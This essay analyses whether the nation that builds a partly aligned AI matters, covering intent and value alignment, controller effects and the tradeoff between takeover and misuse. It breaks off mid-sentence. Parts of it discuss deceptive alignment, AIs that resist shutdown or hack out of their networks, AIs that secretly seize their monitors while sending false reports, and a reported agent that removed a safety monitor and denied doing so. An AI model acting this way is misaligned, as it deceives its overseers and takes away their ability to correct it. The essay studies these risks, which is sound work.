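# Partly aligned AI and the values of the nation that controls it

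## Whether it matters who builds an AI that may escape control

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and people in both countries describe the competition as a race to superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Many who expect one soon also think its makers could lose control of it, and they disagree about whether it would then matter which country had built it.

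One camp sees the race as the most important fact about AI. In an essay against safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the reasoning behind such statements, which is that the more important one expects AI to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first.

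The opposing camp answers that if countries race to build an AI nobody can control, the one that finishes first loses along with everyone else. A few people also think it doesn't matter who wins, but they aren't worried about losing control. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in an interview that it "does not matter" whether China or America gets there first. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* criticizes him for seeing no evidence that Chinese-trained models could be dangerous.

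### How developers make a model, and how they could lose control of one

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses a huge set of numbers (its weights) to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers run a large part of the internet through the model and adjust the weights little by little to improve its predictions. The model picks up grammar, facts and a great deal about how people argue, praise and condemn. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score.

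Post-training alone can change a model a lot, including in ways its developers did not choose. The Beijing company Z.ai built its August 2026 model on the same pretrained base as its June model, GLM-5.2, and changed only the post-training. On the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, the company reports a 50% improvement on its own coding test and says the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew faster than its developers had expected.

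A builder's country can therefore influence an AI through the pretraining text and through developers' choices in post-training. Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. The June 2026 essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who think that post-training refines a character the model has already learned to play, without changing its basic nature.

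Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what some person or group wants, so an AI can be perfectly aligned with its owner and with nobody else. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage explains why aligning AI with anyone's wishes is hard. The training data are too vast for anyone to check, researchers struggle to understand what happens inside the models, and reinforcement learning rewards things that only roughly track what people want. Coding models already sometimes produce something that a person will mistake for a solution. Brundage's central point is that developers find it increasingly easy to make a system that knows what people want, but still hard to make one that cares.

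The worst failure is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against the wishes of every human controller. A controller is the person, company or government whose instructions the AI in fact follows. Brundage describes how a takeover could begin. Almost any ambitious goal, even a harmless one like advancing mathematics, is easier to reach without interference. A capable system with such a goal might hack its way out of the network it runs on, and people might then be unable to correct it or shut it down.

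### The argument that the builder does not matter

With those terms in place, the case for indifference is short:

1. Advanced AI will probably be misaligned: its aims will not be the ones that people wanted it to have.
2. A misaligned AI acts the same way whoever built it.
3. So the builder's nation hardly matters.

The conclusion also rests on the seldom-stated assumption that American and Chinese developers are about equally likely to fail. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online debate, one participant gives reasons to think the risk is higher in China, pointing out that it has far fewer organisations working on the control of superintelligent systems and that its laboratories have published less about how they would attempt it. *China won't win the AI race* suggests the risk may be lower there, because a ruling party obsessed with keeping power has every reason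 to stop an AI that could threaten it. But the essay also raises the concern that officials under such a party would hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl. These are all inferences from how institutions usually behave, and nobody has measured the difference in risk.

Two arguments support the premise that a misaligned AI acts the same whoever built it. If its goals are an accidental by-product of training, they should not reflect the nationality of its engineers. And whatever its goals are, it will have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* says that if alignment is impossible, "it doesn't matter which country builds" the monster that kills everyone.

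But this works only if the AI either does what decent people everywhere would want or keeps nothing of what its makers wanted or taught it. The participant who wrote about the monster also argued, in the same comment, that American writing about rights and fairness goes into American models by default and makes them better. So on this view, the builder's culture shapes the AI until alignment fails, and then its influence disappears completely. That could be true, but it needs an argument, and the comment does not give one.

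Between those extremes lies partial alignment, meaning any outcome short of an AI that reliably pursues broadly shared human values but better than one that keeps nothing its makers wanted. Three such outcomes matter most for the question of who builds it:

- an AI that obeys whoever operates it, for good or ill;
- an AI that is loyal to a particular state or its rulers, even against the wishes of the person using it;
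- an AI that escapes everyone's control but keeps some of the values it absorbed in training.

A defender of the argument can object that an obedient or loyal AI has not escaped, so it counts as a success and the premise about misaligned AI still holds. That is fair, but "success" then includes an AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders, and among successes it matters very much which nation built the AI. The escaped AI with inherited values is harder for the defender to set aside, because it is misaligned by anyone's definition and whether it would act the same whoever built it is an open empirical question.

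### The remaining five percent

Another reply is that even someone who is 95% sure advanced AI will end in disaster should care which country leads. On this view, a runaway AI is equally bad whoever built it, but in the other 5% of cases the leading country may come to dominate the world, and it matters enormously which country that is.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, the same for both builders, and let *D* be how much better things go under one nation than under the other if there is no disaster. *D* is a controller effect: the change in the value of an outcome when one swaps only the nation that controls or builds the AI. Then the expected difference between the two builders is

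(1 − *p*) × *D*

which at 95% comes to a twentieth of *D*. People who make this reply are right that a twentieth is not zero. Someone who would give up a great deal to avoid living permanently under one of the two governments should still give up something to shift the odds.

How much that person should give up is a separate question, because racing may change *p*. Brundage notes that the three leading American developers each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. If racing raised the risk of disaster from 95% to 96%, the chance of avoiding it would fall from 5% to 4%, a loss of a fifth of the good futures. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that to justify a race, America would have to end up better off than under some other policy. Ending up ahead of China is not enough, since an arms race can leave both sides worse off. A person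 can care which country leads and still want both to slow down.

The reply also takes over the assumption of two outcomes without noticing. It puts the builder's influence at zero in 95% of cases. Suppose instead that an escaped AI keeps a little of what it learned, and write *E* for the difference that the builder's nation makes after an escape. The full expression becomes

(1 − *p*) × *D* + *p* × *E*

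and at 95% the weight on *E* is nineteen times the weight on *D*. A pessimist who wants to know whether the builder matters should therefore worry mostly about *E*, the very term that both sides of this exchange have dropped. If *E* really is zero, nothing changes. If it is even a nineteenth as large as *D*, it counts for as much as all the cases in which humans stay in charge.

*D* combines quite different cases. An AI with good values of its own, which would refuse a cruel order, might treat the world in much the same way whether it was built in California or Beijing, whereas an obedient AI would do whatever its controller wants. Most of what people fear from a rival's victory applies to obedient or loyal AI.

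### Why some expect the first nation to gain decisive power

*D* is enormous only if being first brings lasting power. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes this as a founding belief of Washington's AI strategy and disputes parts of it. In the usual argument, AI that can do AI research speeds up work on its successor, which speeds up work on the next, so a lead of a few months grows. The leading country then applies its better systems to weapons, hacking and industry faster than its rival can respond. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* defines the result, a decisive strategic advantage, as an "unassailable and uncounterable" ability to project force, and adds that hardly anyone has examined the idea properly.

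The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear weapons limit the advantage a country can gain from leading in AI. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need a first strike to work without having been able to test it in real conditions. The defender can use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and deliver warheads by other routes. Fearon concludes that even a country with a massive economic and military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The Lowy Institute observes that the history of the bomb fits both views on whether being first matters, since it mattered greatly who built one first in the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second or third made a difference in the Cold War.

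If Fearon is right, the country that comes second keeps its own government and its deterrent, so *D* is smaller, though economic and diplomatic dominance would still be worth having. Believing in a decisive advantage is still dangerous. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they expect, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain such an advantage may attack to prevent it. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar criticism of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 case for an American lead, arguing that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to make it one.

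### Where American and Chinese developers stand in late 2026

American developers lead Chinese ones by about six to eight months on most measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never closer than four. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, got similar results. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that June model about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*,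 placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their new benchmark, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. Hacking ability is a partial exception, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that America can no longer assume a safe six-month lead there. China also has more strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted dozens, compared with three leading developers in America.

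Other reports suggest that American and Chinese AI are nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate of a 2.7% performance gap, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. A small gap can hide a large difference in ability when models score close to the maximum on a test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

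America's lead in resources is wider than its lead in models. An Astral Codex Ten essay estimated in late 2025 that America had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of perhaps one to two years. The essay also calculates that large exports of American chips could cut that advantage to about two to one. With the two countries this close, few real decisions are between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests a more realistic choice, in which America is first either way and China is either six to twelve months behind or three to six. How much the extra months matter depends on how quickly AI improves once it does most of the research itself.

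## What partial alignment means

People who call an AI "partly aligned" may mean that it serves one person well and everyone else badly, that it shares most but not all of what people care about, or that it behaves well in the situations its developers tested and badly in one they never thought of. These meanings differ in whether they concern whom the AI is aligned to, how closely, or in which situations, and an AI can do well on one of these and terribly on another.

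In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out that a claim about alignment is incomplete until it specifies what the AI is aligned with.

### Aligned to whom

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants the results to be fair. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are still biased, so it does not do what Ted wanted. In another example, Mark builds a program that recommends posts on a social network to keep people engaged. It works, but it also makes politics more polarised, and Mark leaves it running. Better engineering would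 help Ted, but Mark's program already does what he wants, so only outside pressure such as law is likely to help the people it harms.

"Fully aligned" can therefore describe an AI that serves humanity or one that serves a single controller perfectly. If a dictator orders an AI to find and silence every critic, and it does so without a mistake, the dictator could fairly call it fully aligned. But judged by the values that humanity broadly shares, it is only partly aligned.

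Nobody could meet that standard completely. Korinek and Balwit call their version of it unattainable in practice, because society's preferences rank only some outcomes against each other. An American and a Chinese developer might teach their AIs the same thing about murder but different things about how much free speech to give up for public order. An AI whose conduct on such disputed questions depends on who built it still falls short of full alignment.

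Lawmakers use the word just as loosely. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues observe that its passages on auditing do not distinguish between kinds of alignment. An auditor could check a model for demographic bias when the worry was that it might copy itself without permission.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Others have since built on this definition. Christiano called it intent alignment in an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast.

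The definition covers an AI's motives but not its ability. Suppose the AI buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H would have preferred oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. An aligned AI can also misunderstand an order, miss a side effect, make a moral mistake or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant but wouldn't make it more aligned.

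The definition doesn't require H to want anything decent. Christiano left that out on purpose because he thinks getting an AI to try to do the right thing is a different problem from working out what the right thing is, and probably needs different techniques. He had earlier used "the alignment problem" to mean the task of building AI that shares human values.

Value alignment means that the AI acts on good values of its own, even when its instructions conflict with those values or don't cover the situation. A value-aligned AI refuses its controller's order to falsify an election count, while an intent-aligned AI obeys. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes the two kinds of alignment as different ways to succeed. Developers can make an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop it, or one that people can stop and redirect when it goes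 wrong.

Optimists and pessimists about alignment often argue past each other because they have different kinds of AI in mind, and they could both be right. Optimists often mean an AI that follows instructions. A rough grasp of what people mean may be enough for that, since the operator can question the AI, correct it and switch it off. Pessimists often reply that nobody knows how to put human values into an AI that will then act alone, where a small error could be permanent.

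A powerful AI's own goal might be to do whatever a certain person wants. No human is quite like that, but the idea isn't contradictory. People often overlook this possibility and assume that only weak AI can take orders, and that a powerful AI with goals must either share human values or be dangerous. It's unclear whether anyone can reliably build this kind of obedient AI. If they can, whether it behaves well will depend entirely on the person giving the orders.

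OpenAI wants its models to obey, within limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions and a developer's outrank a user's. A few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, hold whatever the user or developer asks. These rules can prevent some of the harms that good values would prevent, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts this approach with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

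### How closely, and in which situations

The effects of partial alignment depend greatly on which values the AI is missing. *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a rough December 2025 note from the research group Forethought, suggests that a model might learn most of its intended values, with exceptions wherever breaking them earned a reward. Honesty is an obvious candidate for such an exception, because a model might learn to lie when the people rating it hold strong but mistaken opinions, or when exaggerating the quality of its work gets a better score. An AI that kept nine-tenths of its developers' values but lost honesty could be harder to correct than one that kept only half of them, including honesty.

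Good behaviour in one situation is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written set of intended behaviours, after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had seen.

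*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared models from different developers across 300,000 scenarios and scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed particular values. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of them diverged in more than 70,000. The researchers linked the sharpest disagreements to problems in OpenAI's written rules. This was a stress test, so everyday requests would presumably produce less disagreement, but the rare situations may be the ones that matter. An American and a Chinese model could answer almost every request the same way and differ only in how they respond to an order to fire on protesters.

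### Different goals with firm prohibitions

An AI can also have the wrong goals and still be unwilling to do what those goals require. In the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines an AI that wants a somewhat different future from the one its users or the world's governments want, but that developed a strong aversion to lying during training. It may not act on its wider preferences, because doing so would mean breaking a rule about its own conduct.

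Shulman thinks such prohibitions are easier to train than good goals. A trainer can often see whether an AI told a lie or stole something, while the AI's advice affects society through many complicated steps, and the effects may take years to show. He thinks law and ordinary morality contain many flat prohibitions for the same reason.

He does not claim that this would make the AI safe. It might refuse to hack the servers it runs on, yet still take over if it only had to press a button. Each prohibition it really holds rules out some of the plans it would otherwise use, and a ban on deception could rule out many. In the takeover that Shulman describes earlier in the interview, AI systems secretly gain control of the computers that are supposed to monitor them, while people keep receiving happy reports and building them more machines. An AI that refused to deceive anyone could not send those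 reports, but it might still keep quiet about what it was doing, unless its aversion to deception also covered silence.

Developers gain time to get more useful work out of the AI, including work on alignment, before it becomes capable enough to defeat the remaining safeguards. Shulman admits that this involves an element of "playing whack-a-mole". An AI might also remove a prohibition by retraining itself, although one that truly disliked lying might not want to become a liar.

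The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, compares such rules to wishes granted by a genie, which go wrong in cases nobody foresaw. Shulman accepts that developers may only manage to instil motives that work well enough in the situations seen in training. Patel then draws a more hopeful comparison with clever people, who rarely try to seize power because they have absorbed rules against what they would have to do. Shulman thinks this leaves out most of the explanation. Any one human is outnumbered and not much stronger than the rest, so even a would-be dictator needs a large coalition, and a criminal cannot use the proceeds of a crime to make a million copies of himself. AI systems that could copy themselves would face much less of that outside pressure, so their prohibitions would have to hold with less support.

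Current models do not reliably have the prohibition in Shulman's example. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Forethought suggests other traits that would make a takeover less likely, including respect for the law, reluctance to kill civilians, caution and impatience. Some of these would be poor qualities in an AI that took over anyway. Developers might want an AI to be unambitious and short-sighted while humans are in charge, but few people would want a ruler with those traits.

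### The swap test

To find a controller effect, keep the AI's capability the same, keep the kind and degree of its alignment the same, swap the nation, and ask whether things go better or worse. If *V*(*o*, *n*) is the value of outcome *o* when nation *n* builds or controls the AI, the controller effect is

*V*(*o*, A) − *V*(*o*, B)

The answer depends on who is judging. An American senator and a Chinese official might agree that the effect is huge but disagree about whether it is good or bad.

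Holding alignment fixed isolates the effect of which nation controls the AI. People who compare an American AI that obeys with a Chinese AI that escapes learn only that escape is bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an obedient AI would be worth 60 under nation A and 20 under nation B, and an escaped AI would be worth nothing under either. If each nation has an even chance of losing control, the expected values are 30 and 10, and the gap of 20 comes entirely from the controller effect. If B's chance of losing control rises to 60%, its expected value falls to 8 and the gap widens to 22. The extra 2 comes from B's poorer safety, since neither nation's values have changed.

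The test also requires deciding which things change when the nation changes. For an AI that obeys, these are the people who give the orders and the laws and institutions that restrain them. For an AI that has escaped, they are the training text and the developers' choices. When an American company runs a Chinese-built model, the orders are American, but any values the model kept after escaping would come from its training in China.

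| Outcome | Whose wishes the AI follows | What the swap changes | Controller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full alignment | Humanity's, so far as people agree | Nothing | None, by definition |
| The AI obeys its operator | The operator's | Who gives the orders, and what restrains them | Possibly very large |
| The AI is loyal to a state | The state's or its rulers' | Which state it serves, whoever is using it | Possibly very large |
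| The AI escapes with inherited values | Nobody's | What it learned in training | Unknown |
| The AI escapes and keeps nothing | Nobody's | Nothing | None, by definition |

The zeros at the top and bottom follow from how the outcomes are defined, so they are not evidence about any real AI.

The effect of changing which country controls an obedient AI depends heavily on the task. It makes no difference if hospitals in Ohio and Sichuan ask for the same diagnosis. It matters when the orders concern surveillance, war or who governs, but only to the extent that American and Chinese controllers want different things or face different limits. A ruthless American official unconstrained by courts or voters might be as bad as a ruthless Chinese official in the same position.

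A loyal AI extends the effect to people with no connection to either country. A civil servant in Kenya who asked one for advice on a port contract would get advice that suited Washington or Beijing. Loyalty also affects how firmly rulers hold power. Shulman notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that governments have always had to recruit soldiers and police from some part of the population and keep them willing to serve. Rulers who could choose the loyalties of AI security forces would be much less restrained by that need, and it would matter a great deal who those rulers were.

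If an AI escapes, swapping American developers for Chinese ones changes the outcome only when training in the two countries produces different values and those differences survive the escape. If developers in both countries train the same firm ban on lying, the ban could matter enormously but contribute nothing to the controller effect. Whether partly human values would leave anything worthwhile after a takeover is a separate question.

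The controller effect starts at zero for an AI that keeps nothing, may peak for one that obeys perfectly, and returns to zero at full alignment. Research that makes AI more obedient can therefore lower the risk of losing control of it while making it matter more who is in control.

### Cases that strain the definitions

An AI might follow every order for three years because it expects its developers to retrain it if it refuses, while planning to take power once nobody can stop it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. By Christiano's definition, the AI is never aligned with its operator, because its motives are wrong throughout, but it still does three years of useful work for its controller. If a government uses that time to disarm a rival, then which nation controls the AI matters a great deal before the AI turns, and perhaps not at all afterwards. The swap test therefore has to be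 applied to each period separately.

Such an AI would be hard to recognise in advance. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI's owners have an alignment problem whenever they cannot properly check what it is doing, even if its goals happen to be right. Forethought considers a more open arrangement, in which a misaligned AI agrees to do useful work or refrain from sabotage as part of a deal with people. Its service would also be conditional, but its controller would know that.

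A controller might order an intent-aligned AI to "do what is right". If the AI takes this to mean whatever the controller would call right, it's an ordinary obedient AI, and the swap may change a lot. If it takes the order as permission to use its own moral judgment, it will act like a value-aligned AI, and its training will matter more than the controller's opinions. But if the controller dislikes the results and cancels the order, an intent-aligned AI will stop, while a value-aligned AI may decide that stopping would be wrong.

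OpenAI's rules discourage the freer reading. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised the rules in October 2026 to ask for more judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. But under the new text, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. An AI following these rules would probably respond to "do what is right" with suggestions and questions.

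The last case involves several AIs with different controllers. Suppose an American and a Chinese AI, both perfectly obedient, negotiate over trade and weapons. Each is aligned with its own side, but their goals still conflict. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* presents a model that measures misalignment across a group of people and AIs and across different problem areas. The two AIs might agree almost completely about pandemics and hardly at all about Taiwan.

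Simply replacing one nation with the other makes little sense here, since both are already at the table. What one can swap is their bargaining strength. Suppose the stronger side gets a share *s* of the influence over the result, and the result is worth the weighted average of what each side would have done alone. Exchanging their positions then changes the value by

(2*s* − 1) × (*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)

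where *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are the values of complete control by each nation. With equal strength the effect is zero. With a 60–40 split it is a fifth of what it would be if one side controlled everything, so a modest lead may matter much less than the rhetoric of a race suggests.

But the averaging is a strong assumption. Successful trade can leave both sides better off than the average, and a war can leave both worse off than if either had simply won. Forethought suggests that AIs are less likely to end up in costly conflicts if they prefer cooperation, dislike risk, feel no spite and do not insist on one idea of a fair deal. Two governments with very different aims might do tolerably well if their AIs had those traits, and very badly otherwise.

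## AI that obeys whoever operates it

Of the partly aligned outcomes, obedient AI is the one developers come closest to building on purpose. OpenAI's October 2026 rules for its models name five values, and the company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The alignment researcher Seth Herd had already argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, will probably try to make it follow instructions instead of giving it human values.

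### Why developers aim for obedience

Customers pay for an AI that does what they ask, and few would rent one that did whatever it thought best for humanity instead. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd adds that a company probably wouldn't release a model that often ignored its users. So even a company that hardly thinks about safety has a reason to train for obedience.

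An obedient AI is also easier to correct. Herd compares it to a good employee whose boss wants a European division, and who shows the boss a plan before spending the whole budget on it. Even an employee who is certain that the boss wants a holiday asks before clearing the boss's calendar. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". Since people can question and correct such an AI, rough obedience might be enough at first. An AI that mostly follows an order to be honest can help its developers find out what is wrong with it.

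Nobody would have time to get through the questions if an AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few days. Herd expected that step to take months or years.

Finally, obedient AI is appealing because nobody has to write down what humanity values. Before releasing an AI that acts on its own values, its makers would have to decide what they want it to do far into the future and express that precisely. An obedient AI only has to work out what people mean by what they say. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models already did this more than 90% of the time, and thought that might be enough if the people in charge checked diligently.

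Herd doesn't recommend building AGI this way and thinks a pause would probably be wiser. Herd argues only that obedience is a safer target than human values, and that the people running AI projects will choose it anyway, partly because it keeps them in charge. Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that "we succeed at technical alignment but fail at societal alignment".

### How instruction-following can fail

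By the later post, Herd had become less confident that obedience is easy to achieve and more confident that developers would try for it. Some of the problems Herd lists would end the AI's obedience, while others would leave it obedient to the wrong people.

An AI whose top priority is its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one. If it has been told to fetch coffee, a new task or a shutdown would stop it from doing so. An AI that puts future instructions first would still have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't be instructed once it is switched off. Herd suggests giving the AI standing orders, ranked by priority: first, shut down when told to; second, stay open to new instructions; third, do the current task. Herd admits this feels like a clumsy hack, although current models handle ranked goals fairly well.

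The AI also has to identify whose orders to follow. Someone might impersonate its controller, the controller might die, or a group that shares control might disagree. More seriously, people can "jailbreak" current models by wording requests so that the model ignores its restrictions. Herd imagines a stranger ordering an AGI to escape, take over the world and put the stranger in charge. Training that stresses obedience could make this worse by making the AI more likely to obey anyone. Whoever jailbreaks the AI controls it, and that person could live in any country.

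Even the rightful controllers may give foolish or malicious orders, and the danger grows with the number of people who command an AGI. Herd suspects that powerful AI would favour whoever strikes first, and so doubts that many owners with many AIs would hold one another in check, as many people hope. The only realistic way Herd sees to keep the number of controllers small is for governments to take control early, perhaps with an agreement between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons under similar incentives.

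Finally, developers train models to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to obey. An AI with a lasting memory can reason about how these aims fit together and remember its conclusions, which amounts to changing its own alignment. Herd thinks an AI trained only to obey would probably go on obeying, but finds it much harder to predict where mixed training leads. A commenter on the post thinks developers should also train AI to have good values, because refusals trained in as a reflex are too brittle and an AI will need such values to weigh the harm its orders might do to other people. Herd accepted that developers might blend obedience with good values and that the values might end up dominating.

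### From a government's aims to an AI's actions

Suppose a government wants to prevent protests against an unpopular law. Its wishes have to pass through the company that built the AI, then the ministry that operates it, and then the wording of an instruction before they affect what the AI does. At each step, someone other than the government may end up controlling the AI.

The government can influence an AI company through laws, contracts and pressure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, warn that a malevolent government could force a company's engineers to retrain an AI for its own purposes. If the company can refuse such a demand and survive, the government is only a powerful customer; otherwise, the government controls the AI, regardless of who owns the company.

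The company holds the weights and writes the rules that outrank its customers' instructions. It also decides who may use its best models. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel recalls that Anthropic's employees had its Mythos model in February, while the public had to wait until about June, and that government involvement then extended the delay almost into July. During those months, Anthropic and the government together decided who could give the model orders.

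A single person inside the company might have more power than either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that developers instilled. An engineer with access to a model's weights, or a thief who copied them, could remove its refusals. A dominant chief executive could tell the engineers to do it. An AI built in America would then serve one person, whose aims might have little to do with what most Americans value.

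When a ministry official turns the policy into an order, the order usually leaves gaps. If the official types "keep the city calm on Saturday", the AI could plan extra buses or draw up a list of people to arrest. The details will follow the official's intentions if the AI checks what the official meant. If it guesses instead, it will fill the gaps from its training, and its choices may reflect the developer's culture even though it is trying to obey.

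If obedient AI replaces government staff, few people may be left to object to an order. A minister who wants an arrest list needs human staff willing to draw it up, and some may stall, resign or tell a journalist. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries that an executive branch staffed by obedient AIs would lose this check, including on acts that are villainous but legal. Courts and voters would remain, but they usually learn of such acts from insiders.

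"American control" or "Chinese control" of an obedient AI can mean several things, and the controller effect depends on which one applies. If a few executives in each country hold the power, the relevant comparison is between those executives, and the two governments' constitutions may matter very little.

If AI projects were nationalised, the same state would own the weights, write the rules and give the orders. Herd points out that a government can control AGI without nationalising it, for example by leaving a company in private hands and dictating whom its AI serves. Nationalisation would still remove a company that might refuse, go to court or warn the public. It would also remove the danger that the company's leaders use the AI to take power. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the law restrains the government compared with the company.

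Nationalisation would also bring the controller effect closer to the difference between the two governments, because a firm's own rules and commercial interests would matter less. But it wouldn't put the whole nation in control. One person would find it hard to capture a project that answered to a legislature and needed several officials to approve any retraining, but much easier to capture a secret project that reported only to a president.

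### The tradeoff between takeover and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine a suspicion that runs through all of this, that success at making AI obey removes one danger and strengthens another. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would be able to dominate humanity.
2. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it may well try to, because power helps with almost any goal.
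3. If it reliably does what some group wants, that group can use it to dominate everyone else.
4. If it is unreliable, the group can't carry out such a plan.
5. So, other things being equal, making AI more aligned with its controllers lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

People tend to overlook the fourth premise. A would-be dictator needs an AI that pursues the same aim for months, through many steps, without starting to pursue its own aims halfway. Alignment research would provide that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback for training. The method's inventors concede in the paper that it also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

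Some philosophers reject the second premise. Sharadin argues that extreme power rarely serves a goal better than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far more capable than people. More resources also always help with a goal without limits, such as maximising pleasure, unlike the goal of having fun tonight. Other critics expect AI to run on competing habits, with no single goal to maximise. The reply is that planning is too useful for an AGI to lack, and that the habits may include seeking power if training rewarded it. These replies make a takeover attempt plausible but don't show that it is likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

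They acknowledge a gap in the third premise. If the group whose wishes the AI follows includes everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside the group to dominate, so they call the result a tradeoff rather than a true dilemma. But they doubt that the gap helps much in practice, because whoever has access to the model can use the same training methods to redirect it. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to jailbreak it, while retraining it requires either the weights or a service that lets customers train it further. Publishing the weights gives everyone the most complete access.

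An AI might also be aligned enough not to attempt a takeover but too unreliable for a dictator's purposes. Conversely, a partly aligned AI might help with a single catastrophic attack and later turn on everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between an AI whose goals match its controller's today and one whose goals change whenever the controller's do. A good instruction-follower would be the second kind, which is much more useful to someone with a long-term plan.

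Developers already try to build AI that refuses to help with misuse, and the two authors agree that a superhuman AI determined to resist misuse would usually succeed. They doubt whether anyone will want such an AI. Customers dislike assistants that refuse their requests, and safety researchers want AI that people can correct, which means that people can also redirect it to something terrible.

The tradeoff doesn't show that obedience is a bad bargain. Let *q* be the probability that an AI obeys, *m* the chance of catastrophe if it does, and *t* the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. The total risk is

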